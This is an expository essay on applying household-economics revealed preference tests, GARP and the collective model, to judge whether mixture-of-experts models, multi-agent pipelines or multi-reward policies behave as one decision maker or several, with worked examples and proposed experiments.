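# Testing whether an AI system behaves like one decision maker or several, with methods from household economics

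## How economists test for one decision maker or several

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what a decision maker could be aiming at from the choices it makes under different prices and budgets. They record what a shopper bought on several occasions, and at what prices, and check whether one stable set of preferences could account for the whole record. A household's purchases come out of one budget, but two or more people with different tastes may have helped choose them. Economists therefore developed a further test, which checks whether a record of purchases could come from several people who share a budget without waste.

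Both tests need only a list of prices and quantities, so economists don't have to interview the shoppers or observe how they decide. This makes the tests worth considering for *composite systems*, which are AI systems built from several parts that each influence the output. Any identifiable part of such a system is a *component*. It is often unclear whether the components share one objective or have conflicting ones.

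Composite systems come in at least three common designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of a word) to a few of the network's many subnetworks, called experts, and blends their outputs. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents, typically language models with different instructions and tools, pass work along. One plans, another carries out the plan, and another checks the result. The third design is a policy trained on several rewards, where a policy is the rule a trained system uses to turn what it observes into actions. Such a policy may be a single network when it runs, and its components are the reward sources that shaped it in training, such as one score for helpfulness and another for avoiding harm.

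A component is a *member* if an analyst assumes, for the purposes of a test, that it has stable preferences of its own. This assumption is easy to accept for a husband and wife but not for an expert subnetwork, and household theory can't help justify it because the theory takes its members as given.

### One utility function

The *unitary model* is the hypothesis that all choices maximise one fixed utility function within the budget. A utility function assigns a number to every bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the decision maker prefers. Economists usually also assume that the decision maker prefers more to less and therefore spends the whole budget.

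For this test, economists infer a buyer's preferences from the buyer's choices. If a buyer takes one bundle when another was affordable, the buyer likes the chosen bundle at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, the buyer must like the chosen one strictly more, since otherwise the buyer could have taken the cheaper bundle and spent the change on a little more of everything. These comparisons form chains in which bundle A is liked at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and so on. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, requires that no chain containing a strict preference return to its starting bundle.

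Suppose a system has 100 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1, it buys 45 units of the first and 10 of the second. When the prices are swapped, it buys 10 units of the first and 45 of the second. It spends exactly 100 each time, though the other bundle would have cost only 65. Each choice therefore reveals a strict preference for the bundle it bought over the other one. No single utility function can rank each bundle above the other, so the system fails the test for a single decision maker.

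Suppose the same system had bought (25,50) at prices (2,1) and (50,25) at prices (1,2). It would again have spent 100 each time, but each bundle would have cost 125 at the other's prices. Since the system could not have afforded either bundle when it bought the other, its choices don't show which one it prefers, and the record passes. A pass can mean that the decision maker is consistent, or only that the budgets never tested its consistency.

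A GARP violation rules out a single utility function, and a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 establishes the converse. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem as follows: a buyer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function could have generated a dataset if and only if the data contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. GARP is therefore the only restriction the unitary model places on a finite list of purchases.

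The theorem has an equivalent form in inequalities, and the collective test later reuses it. For each observation k, look for a utility level U_k and a positive number λ_k, the utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. Write p_k·q_s for the cost of bundle s at the prices of observation k. The data fit the unitary model exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every pair of observations,

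U_s − U_k ≤ λ_k (p_k·q_s − p_k·q_k).

In the failing example, the first observation requires U_2 − U_1 ≤ −35λ_1 and the second requires U_1 − U_2 ≤ −35λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −35(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 must be positive. When numbers that satisfy the inequalities exist, economists can use them to construct a utility function that fits the data.

In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) used this to build a practical test of utility maximisation that does not assume any particular formula for the utility function. A poor fit to a specific formula may only mean that the formula is wrong. A GARP failure cannot be explained that way, but it still has several possible explanations. The (45,10) and (10,45) record could come from two people taking turns, one person whose tastes changed in between, or one person who made a mistake.

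The mathematics does not require a human buyer. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adapt their signals to the targets they track, in order to detect whether a radar is maximising some utility function. The targets' manoeuvres take the place of prices, and the resources the radar devotes to tracking take the place of quantities. Krishnamurthy also asks how an observer could tell whether several radars are coordinating efficiently.

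### Several members and one budget

The main alternative to the unitary model of the household goes back to *Rational Household Labor Supply* (Chiappori 1988), which models the household as two members who make Pareto-efficient decisions. A decision is *Pareto-efficient* when no member could do better without another doing worse. The 1988 model has only three goods, and the economist sees total consumption and how much each member works. *Collective Labor Supply and Welfare* (Chiappori 1992) keeps efficiency as the only assumption about how the household decides and allows the members to care about each other. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori 1998) generalizes the model to cases where the economist may see only the household's total purchases, and not who used what or which goods the members shared.

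The *collective model* is the hypothesis that choices are a Pareto-efficient compromise among members with different utility functions. With two members, it amounts to this. On each occasion the household picks its purchases, and their division, so as to maximise

U₁ + μU₂

within the budget. The number μ is the *Pareto weight* of the second member relative to the first, and economists usually read it as bargaining power. It may differ on every occasion. Prices may shift it, and so may incomes or a change in the law, and the general test places no limit on how far it moves.

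A household with several members can fail GARP mainly because the weight μ is free to change. Suppose μ never changed. For any basket of goods, one could then work out the best division between the members and write down the resulting value of U₁ + μU₂. That value depends on the basket alone, so it is itself a utility function, and the household maximises it every time. Even if its two members were quite different, the household would pass GARP, and nobody could tell it from a single person by its total purchases. The unitary test can therefore detect changes in the compromise between members, but not the mere presence of several members.

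The failing example is easy to explain if the weight μ can change between observations. If the first member cares only about the first good and the second member only about the second, each with utility equal to the logarithm of the amount, then maximising the weighted sum divides spending between the two goods in the ratio 1 to μ. At prices (2,1) the system spent 90 on the first good and 10 on the second, so μ was 1/9. At prices (1,2) it spent 10 and 90, so μ was 9. Both members' preferences stayed the same while control of the budget shifted from the first member to the second.

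Chiappori's 1992 paper describes efficient group decisions in two stages. The members first divide the money between them according to a *sharing rule*, and then each spends their part as they like. In this example, the rule gave the first member 90 out of 100 on one occasion and 10 out of 100 on the other. This description works well when members consume separately and do not affect each other, but it needs adjusting when they share goods.

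The collective model is one way to represent a household of several people, and its assumption that they reach an efficient outcome is a real restriction. In their survey of household models, Chiappori and Mazzocco discuss it alongside noncooperative models, in which members act separately and may well waste something they could have shared. A record that no efficient household could produce might therefore still come from an inefficient household of several people.

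### Personalised prices and quantities

An economist testing the collective model on household totals has to do so without knowing who got what or how much each member valued it. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) derives a condition that makes this possible without assuming a formula for anyone's preferences.

The quantity of each good purchased divides into what the first member consumes privately, what the second member consumes privately, and what both use. A *private good* benefits one member, while a *public good*, such as heating, benefits several at once. The same good can be partly private and partly public. The economist sees only the total and may consider any division that adds up to it. The parts of such a division are called *personalised quantities*.

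The price of each good can also be divided between the members. Suppose that a unit of heating costs 10. The household buys heating until the last unit is worth just 10 to the two members together, perhaps 7 to one and 3 to the other. These amounts are their *personalised prices*, which add up to the market price. They follow from the household's maximisation. At the best purchase, the marginal utility of a good to the first member, plus μ times its marginal utility to the second, is proportional to its price, and each of the two terms is proportional to that member's share. The same applies to private consumption, because the model lets one member take pleasure in what the other consumes. A member who does not care about the other's private goods has a personalised price of zero for them.

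Dividing the purchases and prices in this way gives each member their own record. Cherchye and colleagues showed that two members with different preferences could have produced the household's purchases if and only if there is a division of quantities and a division of prices under which both members' records satisfy GARP. The proof uses Afriat's inequalities once for each member. The version in the 2005 draft, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2005), *The collective model of household consumption*, also gives a set of weights. On each occasion, μ can be the first member's λ divided by the second member's. In the logarithm example, an extra unit of money was worth 1/90 to the first member and 1/10 to the second at prices (2,1), so their ratio is the 1/9 found above.

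The collective model is easier for a household to pass than the unitary model because it only needs some division to fit. An economist testing the unitary model checks one record, but rejecting the collective model requires showing that every possible division fails, and there are infinitely many. This makes the condition awkward to compute. The economist also learns little from a pass about what happens inside the household, since the division that fits may look nothing like the one that took place.

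### A record that no two members could produce

Even a model this permissive can fail. The draft by Cherchye and colleagues gives an example with three goods and three observations. The household buys (8,2,1) at prices (5,2,1), then (2,1,8) at prices (2,1,5), then (1,8,2) at prices (1,5,2). Each time it buys 8 units of the most expensive good. The cost of each bundle at each set of prices is as follows.

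| Prices | Cost of (8,2,1) | Cost of (2,1,8) | Cost of (1,8,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2,1) | **45** | 20 | 23 |
| (2,1,5) | 23 | **45** | 20 |
| (1,5,2) | 20 | 23 | **45** |

The bundle that the household bought always costs 45, and the other two *together* cost 43.

No pair of members can account for this. Each member did best, by their own judgment, on one of the three occasions, so at least one occasion was best for neither. If that was the third, each member did at least as well on the first or second, though perhaps not on the same one.

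On the third occasion the household had 45 to spend. It could have bought the bundles from the first and second occasions together for 43 and divided each of them as it did before. Each member would then have had everything they had on whichever of those occasions they preferred, plus their share of the other bundle, and the remaining 2 would have bought a little more of every good. (If both members preferred the same earlier occasion, that bundle alone would have been enough, for 20 or 23.) Both members could have done better, so the actual purchase was not efficient. Every row of the table has the same pattern, so the same argument applies to whichever occasion neither member liked best. The argument doesn't depend on the members' weights, so shifts of power between them cannot reconcile the purchases with efficient choice by two members.

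That argument assumes that neither member minds what the other consumes, since otherwise buying both bundles together might not help everyone. Cherchye and colleagues make this assumption and concede in the draft that it may be restrictive in some cases, such as tobacco. They reply that a non-smoker may value the smoker's pleasure more than they mind the smoke, and that couples find ways around the problem, such as smoking outside. Their reply seems reasonable for households, but the assumption looks less safe for a policy trained on several rewards, where one reward may penalise exactly what another reinforces. If a member dislikes a good, buying both bundles together can leave that member worse off, and the contradiction no longer follows.

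The example is also more extreme than it may look. If the three 8s become 6s, the household buys (6,2,1), (2,1,6) and (1,6,2) at the same prices. On each occasion, the bundle it buys costs 35 and the other two cost 18 and 19. GARP still fails badly, since the household could always have had either of the other bundles for little more than half the money. But two members can now explain all three purchases. Suppose the first member gets the whole first purchase, the second member gets the whole third, and they split the second, (2,1,6), into (1,1,3) for the first member and (1,0,3) for the second. At the prices of that day, these parts cost 18 and 17. The first member would have needed 19 to buy the first bundle instead, and the second member would have needed 18 to buy the third. Neither could afford it, so each member's choices are consistent.

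The same division fails with the 8s because the first member's part would have to be worth less than 23 and the second member's less than 20, and two such parts cannot add up to 45.

So a wide range of behaviour is too inconsistent for one decision maker but still possible for two. Economists can rule out two members only if purchases are heavily skewed towards goods when they are relatively expensive.

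### Why two goods or two observations are never enough

Cherchye and colleagues also showed that, when only group totals are visible, the smallest dataset that can reject the two-member model has three goods and three observations. With fewer of either, every possible record passes the test.

With only two goods, any record can be explained as the choices of two members, however many observations it has. In this explanation, the first member consumes all of the first good, the second member consumes all of the second, and each cares only about their own good. Each member wants more of that good, and a larger amount costs more than a smaller amount at any given price. Neither member's record can therefore contain a cycle with a strict preference in it, so both satisfy GARP. This is the same explanation that worked for (45,10) and (10,45).

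Suppose there are two observations, with any number of goods, and the first member consumes everything on the first occasion and the second member everything on the second. On the occasion when a member consumed nothing, they also had no money, so they could not have afforded their basket from the other occasion. No cycle can form, so both members pass again.

In this second story, a member who receives nothing need not have a weight of zero, which the model rules out. A low enough positive weight is sufficient. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in their *Supplement to "The Collective Model of Household Consumption"*, call the arrangement "situation-dependent dictatorship" and show that strictly positive, finite weights can support it. The same reasoning extends to larger groups, for which the number of goods and the number of observations must each exceed the number of members.

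The three-good minimum is lower than the one in Browning and Chiappori's work, which used calculus. They studied how a household's demand for each good responds to small changes in each price, after compensation for the lost purchasing power. For a single decision maker, these responses form a symmetric table, so the effect of the price of bread on the demand for milk equals the effect of the price of milk on the demand for bread. For an efficient couple, the table is a symmetric one plus a simple correction (a matrix of rank one), because prices also affect the couple's balance of power, which is a single number. Distinguishing such a table from an arbitrary one requires at least five goods. The revealed preference test needs only three because it uses a different property of the table, roughly that demand falls when a good's own price rises. Buying 8 units of the most expensive good every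 time violates that property.

This minimum matters for anyone designing an experiment on an AI system. Suppose that an experimenter offers a pipeline a trade-off between two priced resources, varies the prices a thousand times and records only the totals. The experimenter can know before collecting the data that they could refute the unitary model but not the hypothesis of two efficient members.

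Meeting the minimum makes a rejection possible, but not necessarily likely. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010), in *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, applied both kinds of test to couples in the Russian Longitudinal Monitoring Survey. The unitary model did not fit the couples' purchases very well, but the general collective model did. They cautioned that the general model might be too permissive for such data to reject. They then tested narrower versions, including one in which the partners share every good and one in which they share none, and most couples fitted those as well. The tests were considerably more powerful when the data also showed how much of certain goods each partner consumed.

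Economists mostly use two kinds of extra information to make the collective model easier to reject. An *assignable good* is a private good for which the observer can see how much each member consumed. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, give clothing as the usual example, because expenditure surveys record men's and women's clothes separately. A *distribution factor* is a variable that changes the members' Pareto weights but not their preferences or the group's budget. *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply* studies two examples, the rules on divorce and the ratio of men to women in the marriage market.

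## Which parts of an AI system can count as members

In the collective model, the household maximises a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. To count as a member, a component needs preferences over the goods that the system buys, because the utility function ranks those goods. Its preferences must also stay the same across all the budgets in the test, because the model lets the Pareto weight μ change from one occasion to the next but holds each member's utility function fixed. The component also needs some influence on the choice. If its weight were zero on every occasion, its preferences would not affect the purchases.

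By Afriat's theorem, any buyer whose choices satisfy GARP chooses as if it maximised a utility function, whatever goes on inside it. Even a two-line program that always spends half its budget on each good meets this condition. An analyst can therefore say that a component has preferences of this kind without showing that it wants anything in the ordinary sense. But the theorem applies only if the component could, at least in principle, face a budget and choose a bundle.

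An analyst can also run the household test on a system's total purchases without deciding who the members are. A pass means only that some pair of utility functions fits those purchases. The requirements for counting as a member matter once the analyst wants to attribute one of those functions to a particular agent, expert or reward.

### Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a typical layer has its own experts and its own router. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the procedure. The router gives each of the layer's N experts a score for the token x, selects a few experts on the basis of those scores and turns their scores into positive weights g_i. All other experts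 get a weight of zero. The experts' contribution to the token is then

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. At the next layer, another router makes a fresh selection for the same token. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of each layer's experts for any one token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only about 6%.

A single purchase therefore involves many calls to experts, none of which returns a bundle of goods. For example, a model with 16 mixture-of-experts layers that uses 8 experts per token in each layer makes 2,560 such calls to announce a purchase in 20 tokens, not counting the tokens of the prompt.

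In this formula, g_i multiplies an expert's output vector, so a high g_i means that the output counts for more in the token's representation. The formula looks a little like the weighted sum of utilities in the collective model, but there the Pareto weight μ multiplies a measure of how well a member does. Nothing in this formula measures whether an outcome is better or worse for an expert, so g_i is not a Pareto weight.

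An expert might still have something like preferences because of what it specialises in. Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in surface features of the text. Herbst and colleagues argue for a third answer. For every expert in selected layers of three models, they gave a language model 20 passages in which that expert contributed the most and had it describe the expert's job in one sentence. A second language model then used each description to pick out further passages in which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

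The experts had narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting, completing the names of chemicals, or supplying the stock phrases of patent documents. Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 experts on sentences written so that a given expert should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer to that word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

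An expert that closes brackets may well help write down a purchase, but it's hard to see how it could rank one bundle above another. Even the patent expert only makes certain words more likely.

*RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the text features that best predict when a router will select a given expert belong to many unrelated small topics, with only some common theme. This doesn't necessarily contradict Herbst and colleagues, who described each expert from the passages where it mattered most, not from everything the router sends it. But it makes stability harder to defend, because if an expert does unrelated jobs in different kinds of text, an analyst has no single role to treat as its lasting concern.

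Some of this literature also refers to experts' preferences, but in a different sense. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average routing weight that each expert receives for Hebrew and for English. By its measure, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen base model have a language preference, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. This measure describes which tokens the router sends to each expert, so an analyst can't use it to infer what an expert would buy.

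*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers an explanation for such patterns, supported by measurements from five models. A router applies a linear formula to the token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts. On this account, specialisation comes from how the whole model arranges its representations. In a budget experiment, prompts that differ only in a few prices will probably produce similar vectors and so select mostly the same experts. An analyst who hoped that changes in routing would act like changes in μ may therefore find that the routing barely changes.

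Experts meet the influence requirement more easily. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Fayyaz and colleagues, who could reliably steer a model by switching off particular experts. It also cites Ying and colleagues (2025) for evidence that a model's abilities come from many experts working together across layers. So a single expert can affect what the system buys, but it seems to compute part of a function rather than have preferences about the result.

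Groups of experts look somewhat more promising, though the most obvious group is a poor candidate. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and found in each a small "standing committee" of experts that received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. The committee is influential and always present, but it mainly handles sentence structure and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it supply knowledge of particular subjects. It therefore seems more like the common machinery of one decision maker than like one party to a compromise. The outside experts aren't obviously better candidates, since a group that holds medical knowledge can supply facts about medicine without favouring medical spending.

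It would make more sense to group experts by their effect on choices. An analyst could switch off one group and offer the remaining model the same budgets. If the model spends more on speed at every set of prices without group A, spends more on accuracy without group B, and still satisfies GARP in both cases, that would be a reason to treat the two groups as having different preferences. The analyst would also have to compare these results with switching off random groups of the same size, because removing any experts may change the choices simply by damaging the model. Even then, the results would describe the model without A, not B alone, since the two groups share the rest of the network. This is only a proposal, and measurements of routing and word prediction don't show whether any such groups exist.

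### Agents that share a model but not a prompt

An agent in a pipeline is a much easier case, because an experimenter can give it a budget and it will return a bundle. But several agents, such as a planner and a reviewer, may be the same language model with identical weights (the numbers a network learns in training, not Pareto weights) and differ only in a paragraph of instructions.

A planner and a reviewer that run on the same model with different prompts can still count as two members. The test examines how a component's choices depend on its budget, and the prompt helps determine that. If the planner and the reviewer choose differently from the same budgets, they have different revealed preferences. The natural candidate for a member is therefore a model together with a fixed prompt. If someone edits the prompt halfway through the experiment, the analyst should treat the result as a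 new member.

The wording of the choices needs to stay fixed too. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Its choices were largely consistent with maximising a utility function, more so than those of human subjects. Telling GPT to answer as someone of a certain age or gender had little effect on its consistency, but rewording the same choices did have an effect. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using GARP and related conditions to evaluate language models, and suggests fixing one role for each batch of choices and testing for consistency within that role.

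That advice only works if an agent with a role prompt is consistent, and the evidence on this is confusing. According to Andrews, a 2025 paper by Wen found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduce compliance with GARP. The numbers in Wen's paper support this less than Andrews implies.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) used system prompts to create a basic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist from OpenAI's o1-mini model. Each agent went through 100 runs of 25 rounds, and in each round it divided 100 points between two products at given prices. Wen reports the number of GARP violations and their severity, measured by the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To calculate it, an analyst counts another bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the buyer spent, and lowers that fraction until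 the contradictions disappear. In the earlier example of (45,10) and (10,45), each bundle cost 65 when the buyer spent 100 on the other, so the CCEI is 0.65. A record that satisfies GARP has a CCEI of 1.

| Who chose | Runs | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 100 | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent (new) | 100 | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 100 | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 100 | 0.298 |
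| GPT, from Chen and colleagues | 100 | 3 | 0.873 |
| Humans, from Chen and colleagues | 347 | 50 | 0.960 |

The specialists did not clearly violate GARP more often than the basic agents. The specialists had 88 and 100 violations, while the basic agents had 99 and 70. Only GPT had far fewer, but its result comes from another experiment with an older model, so it can't isolate the effect of a role prompt. The evidence that roles harm consistency comes from the CCEI, where the specialists do look much worse.

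But those CCEI figures are hard to believe. Wen describes the violation count only as a frequency of contradictions across rounds. If it is the number of runs, out of 100, with at least one contradiction, then 97 of the GPT runs had a CCEI of 1 and the average must be at least 0.97, but the table gives 0.873. (Andrews gives the averages in the same study by Chen and colleagues as above 0.997.) For the biotechnology expert, the 12 runs without a violation would contribute 0.12 to the average of 0.127, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. If the agent spent all its points, a CCEI that low requires some price to change more than a hundredfold between rounds. An error in recording the choices or computing the index seems a more likely explanation than the biotechnology expert's preferences. If the counts refer to something other than runs, this arithmetic doesn't apply, but then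 it's unclear what they mean.

Wen's experiment also used only two goods. With two goods, every record of choices fits some pair of efficient members, so the data couldn't show whether a specialist's contradictions came from two conflicting sets of preferences. It makes sense to run the GARP test on each agent, with its actual prompt, before calling it a member.

A prompt may also fix some of an agent's preferences and leave others loose. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned personas to five language models and measured how much their answers varied across prompts and repeated runs, on a scale from 0 (always the same trait) to 1 (as varied as possible). Llama-3.3 70B's political stance scored 0.40 when the persona specified one, and between 0.71 and 0.79 when the persona specified something else, such as an occupation or a mood. Other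 traits stayed fairly steady even when the persona didn't specify them. Personality scored 0.16 when the persona specified only an occupation, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to stereotypes and the model's defaults.

This suggests that prompts should cover the goods in the experiment. An agent told to review code for security flaws may trade off thoroughness against speed in a stable way but have no settled preference between memory and storage. On matters that the prompts don't cover, agents with the same weights will probably use the same defaults. Their preferences may then be so similar that they have little to compromise on.

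### Orchestrators

Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary code that hands out work and combines the results. If it only reconciles what the agents ask for, it is part of the group's decision process. It sets how much weight each agent gets and contributes no utility function of its own. A fixed voting rule and the router in a mixture-of-experts model both work this way.

An orchestrator whose instructions include keeping costs down or finishing quickly may also have preferences, which would make it another member. An analyst can look for these preferences when the other agents agree. Suppose a planner and a reviewer care about the same totals, and each would use a given budget to buy 60 units of computing time and 40 units of checking. Any efficient compromise between just those two is (60,40), whatever their weights. If the orchestrator buys (80,20) at the same cost, it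 is either combining their preferences badly or adding its own preference for computing time. Regular departures in one direction that are consistent across prices would point to a preference. The analyst shouldn't count every orchestrator as a member just to be safe, because each extra member makes the collective model harder to reject.

### Reward sources that are absent at run time

Developers usually leave a reward source out of the finished system, so it can't take part in any purchase in the way that an agent does. It can still be a member in an as-if sense. Training on two rewards typically pushes a policy towards outputs with a high value of

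R₁ + wR₂,

where w is the weight on the second reward. If the training works well, the policy chooses as though it were maximising this sum, which has the same form as the sum in the collective model. A charity whose trustees carry out the wishes of two dead founders is in a similar position. The trustees make all the decisions, but the founders' wishes explain the spending.

A reward source may be the candidate with the clearest preferences. The analyst may have the reward function itself and can then compute its score for any bundle, whereas an agent's preferences have to be inferred from its choices. But many rewards score text. If the policy announces its purchase in a sentence, the score may depend on the sentence's politeness or length as well as on what the policy buys. The analyst would need to keep the wording fixed, change only the quantities and check that the scores respond. A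 reward that falls as the policy buys more of some good also violates the assumption, discussed above, that no member dislikes what the group buys.

The reward function is stable after training, but the policy may have learned something that was only correlated with the reward during training. At unfamiliar prices, it could then choose bundles that score badly on both R₁ and R₂. The rewards would then still describe what the developers aimed for, but not the preferences behind the policy's choices.

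Each reward's influence on the policy depends on the weight w. If w never changes, the policy passes the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), just as a household with a fixed bargaining weight μ does, even though the training code contains two rewards.

### Testing a component alone and inside the system

An analyst who knew each component's preferences could test much more than whether some pair of members fits the totals. The obvious way to learn them is to observe each component on its own, but this helps only if its preferences are the same inside the system.

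Economists have the same problem with couples, because they often use the preferences of people who live alone to explain what couples buy. Hubner (2026, *It's complicated*) tests whether this is justified. The data don't show who consumed what in a couple, and no one appears in them both alone and in a couple, so Hubner compares populations. The hypothesis is that preferences have the same distribution among single men as among partnered men, and likewise for women.

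The test uses three goods and three periods, which is the smallest dataset that can reject the two-member model. Hubner first sorts people into types. A single person's type records which of their bundles they could have afforded in which other periods. Six such comparisons with two possible answers each give 2⁶ = 64 types, some of which violate GARP. For a couple, Hubner makes the same six comparisons with the couple's total purchases. Three more comparisons record, for each period, whether the couple could have afforded the bundles from both other periods *together*, which gives 2⁹ = 512 types of couple. The extra comparisons belong to the Collective Axiom of Revealed Preference, a set of conditions on total purchases that any efficient couple must meet. They ruled out two members when the household bought 8 units of the most expensive good every time.

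Hubner then matches a couple with a single man and a single woman, and asks whether the couple's purchases would still be efficient if the husband had the single man's preferences and the wife had the single woman's. Suppose the single man's choices imply that he prefers the second period to the first, and the single woman's imply that she prefers the third to the first. If the couple could have bought the second- and third-period bundles together in the first period, they should have, because both spouses would have been better off. This pairing is therefore incompatible with stable preferences. Of the 512 × 64 × 64 = 2,097,152 possible combinations of types, 475,136 are consistent with the collective axiom when the spouses' preferences are unknown, but only 2,996 when the spouses must have the preferences of the two singles.

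The data show what share of couples, single men and single women belongs to each type, but not which single resembles which spouse. If preferences are stable, some mixture of the 2,996 remaining combinations must reproduce all of those shares. Hubner's test statistic is the squared distance between the observed shares and the closest such mixture, multiplied by the sample size. This follows the standard test of random utility models, in which a distribution of preferences generates the frequencies of choices. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, Hubner recalculates it on 500 random resamples of the data. In simulations with 500 households of each kind, the test almost always detected unstable preferences when 15% of the population had them.

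Hubner rejects stable preferences in panels from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain, but only the Dutch result is convincing. The Dutch panel covers purchases of clothing, food and drink, and recreation by 605 couples and 463 singles. Its p-value, the probability of so large a distance if preferences were stable, rounds to 0.000. The rejection persists in four of six groups divided by age and education, although the evidence is less clear for goods that couples share, such as housing and transport. The Russian data cover dairy, bread and meat. Across ten combinations of years, their p-values range from 0.002 to 0.176, and only two are below 0.05. In the Spanish data, four of ten combinations have p-values below 0.05 and others reach as high as 0.498, but each sample includes only 4 to 15 single people.

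Even the Dutch result doesn't show that living together changes anyone's tastes. People with certain preferences may be more likely to find a partner or to want one, and this alone would make the single and partnered populations differ. Hubner's hypothesis rules out both explanations, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Unlike Hubner, an experimenter working with AI agents can run the same agent both alone and in the pipeline. The experimenter can also keep prices identical and repeat the runs as often as necessary. Selection is not a concern, since the agent's tastes did not determine whether it was in the pipeline, whereas a person's tastes may influence whether they marry.

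The following simple version of the check is only a proposal. The experimenter first offers the agent, on its own, a range of budgets and confirms that its choices satisfy GARP. The experimenter then runs the pipeline and records what the agent buys with its share of the budget, assuming this can be traced. Finally, the experimenter applies GARP to both sets of choices together.

Suppose that the agent, working alone, has 50 to spend at prices (2,1) and buys (20,10). In the pipeline, it has 50 to spend at prices (1,2) and buys (10,20). Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 40, so the two choices contradict each other and no single utility function describes the agent in both settings. If its choices are consistent over many budgets within each setting, the contradiction comes from the move between them.

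Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some contradictions will appear by chance. The experimenter can estimate how many by running the agent alone twice and pooling those two records. The contradictions count as evidence that the pipeline matters only if there are more of them than this estimate.

Sometimes the experimenter can see only the pipeline's total purchases. Records of what each agent bought alone are still useful, because they limit which divisions of the totals are plausible. As in the test by Cherchye and colleagues, the experimenter looks for a division under which every member is consistent, but each agent's part must now also fit with what that agent bought alone. If both agents in a pipeline avoid expensive goods when alone, but the pipeline keeps buying them, such a division would be hard to find.

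The agent's input is the main thing that could still differ between the two settings. Inside a pipeline, it includes messages from other agents, earlier decisions and perhaps a long transcript. Some of this is information that may change the agent's choices without changing its preferences over finished products. For example, a reviewer who learns that the code already has a full set of tests may want fewer new ones. Other parts of the context may act more like a change of prompt. GPT was sensitive to how Chen and colleagues worded its choices, which suggests that even an uninformative message could matter. Agents with the same weights differ only in their input, so they may become more alike as they share more text. Reusens and colleagues found that extra context made personas more consistent, which is mildly reassuring, but that context was a short conversation with another model, not a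 transcript full of other agents' aims.

An experimenter can check for this by replaying the transcript. The agent gets everything it would have read in the pipeline before the decision, but it alone decides how to spend the budget. If it chooses as it did with the bare prompt, the shared context has not changed its preferences. If it chooses differently, the agent with the transcript is the better candidate for a member and needs its own GARP test.

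Shared goods can also make stable preferences look unstable. Hubner gives the example of two people who drive to work. Alone, each pays the full price of petrol, but as a couple they can share the car and spend the savings on other things. An observer who ignored the sharing might conclude that their tastes had changed. The same problem arises when two agents use the same search index or test results, so the experimenter has to compare their choices at personalised prices instead of market prices.

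For reward sources, the closest equivalent is to train a second policy on one of the rewards and compare its choices with the original's. The two policies are different networks with different training histories, so this is more like comparing a husband with a single man than observing the same person twice.

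## What plays the part of a budget and of prices

A household faces prices and a budget whether or not an economist is studying it. Most AI systems don't buy things the way a household does, so an experimenter using these tests has to decide what the system chooses between and what limits its choices.

The choice must meet four conditions. First, the analyst must know every bundle the system could have chosen. Second, the trade-offs between goods must vary from one observation to the next. If prices and the budget never change, all bundles that use up the budget cost the same, so no choice reveals a strict preference and GARP cannot fail. Third, the budget must bind, so that more of one good means less of another. Fourth, a change in prices must affect only which bundles the system can choose, not its preferences among them.

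To know the feasible set, the experimenter also needs the prices of things that the system did not buy. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, study the barcode records of 1,664 Danish households. The records include a product's price only when the household buys it, so on average 98% of the prices are missing, and it is often impossible to work out what one day's shopping would have cost on another day. An experimenter testing an AI system can avoid this problem by logging the price of every resource at each decision, including resources that the system ignores.

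An experimenter can set a budget in two ways. With a *stated budget*, the experimenter lists prices in a prompt and asks the system for an allocation, which usually has no consequences. This measures how the system answers questions about allocation. With an *operating budget*, the system uses real tokens, tool calls, money or time on a task, so the experimenter can measure what it uses when it works.

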